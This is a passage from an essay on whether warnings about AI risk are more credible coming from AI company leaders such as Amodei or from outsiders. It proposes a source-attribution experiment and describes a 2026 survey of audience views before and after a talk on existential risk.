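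Gates and DiCaprio can also change their habits without giving up what made them famous. A campaigner can end complaints about his jet by selling it, with some inconvenience, but Amodei could end the complaints about him only by closing or transforming the company that gives people a reason to listen to him. An AI executive who did that would be in a similar position to Hinton or Coxon, with more credibility but no control over a frontier model.

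Defenders of celebrities who campaign on climate change, such as Leonardo DiCaprio, say that critics bring up their private jets to avoid talking about the climate. That is often true, and the celebrities' travel doesn't affect the evidence for climate change, which can be checked without relying on them. The defence works less well for AI companies because some of the evidence about frontier AI is available only from them. People who distrust the companies therefore have a reason to doubt that evidence as well as the companies' character.

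### Changing only the name

No one appears to have published a version of Hovland and Weiss's experiment that uses a warning about AI, so the comparison between company leaders and other people rests on individual cases and on research from other fields. To run one, researchers could write a paragraph saying that AI might escape human control and attribute it at random to Amodei, Musk, Hinton, a former employee or a YouTuber. Another group would read it without a name, a comparison missing from the original experiment. Researchers would ask separately whether readers thought the danger was real and whether they trusted the speaker.

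*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest study in subject matter. It surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who works for a non-profit, argued that superhuman AI would threaten human survival, and Greg Kestin, a physicist, then put objections to him. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

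Soares's talk shows that a speaker from outside the companies can move some listeners, at least for an evening. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them already put the risk at about 50% or more. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own speech. Most importantly, nobody heard the same talk from Amodei, who might have moved the audience just as far.
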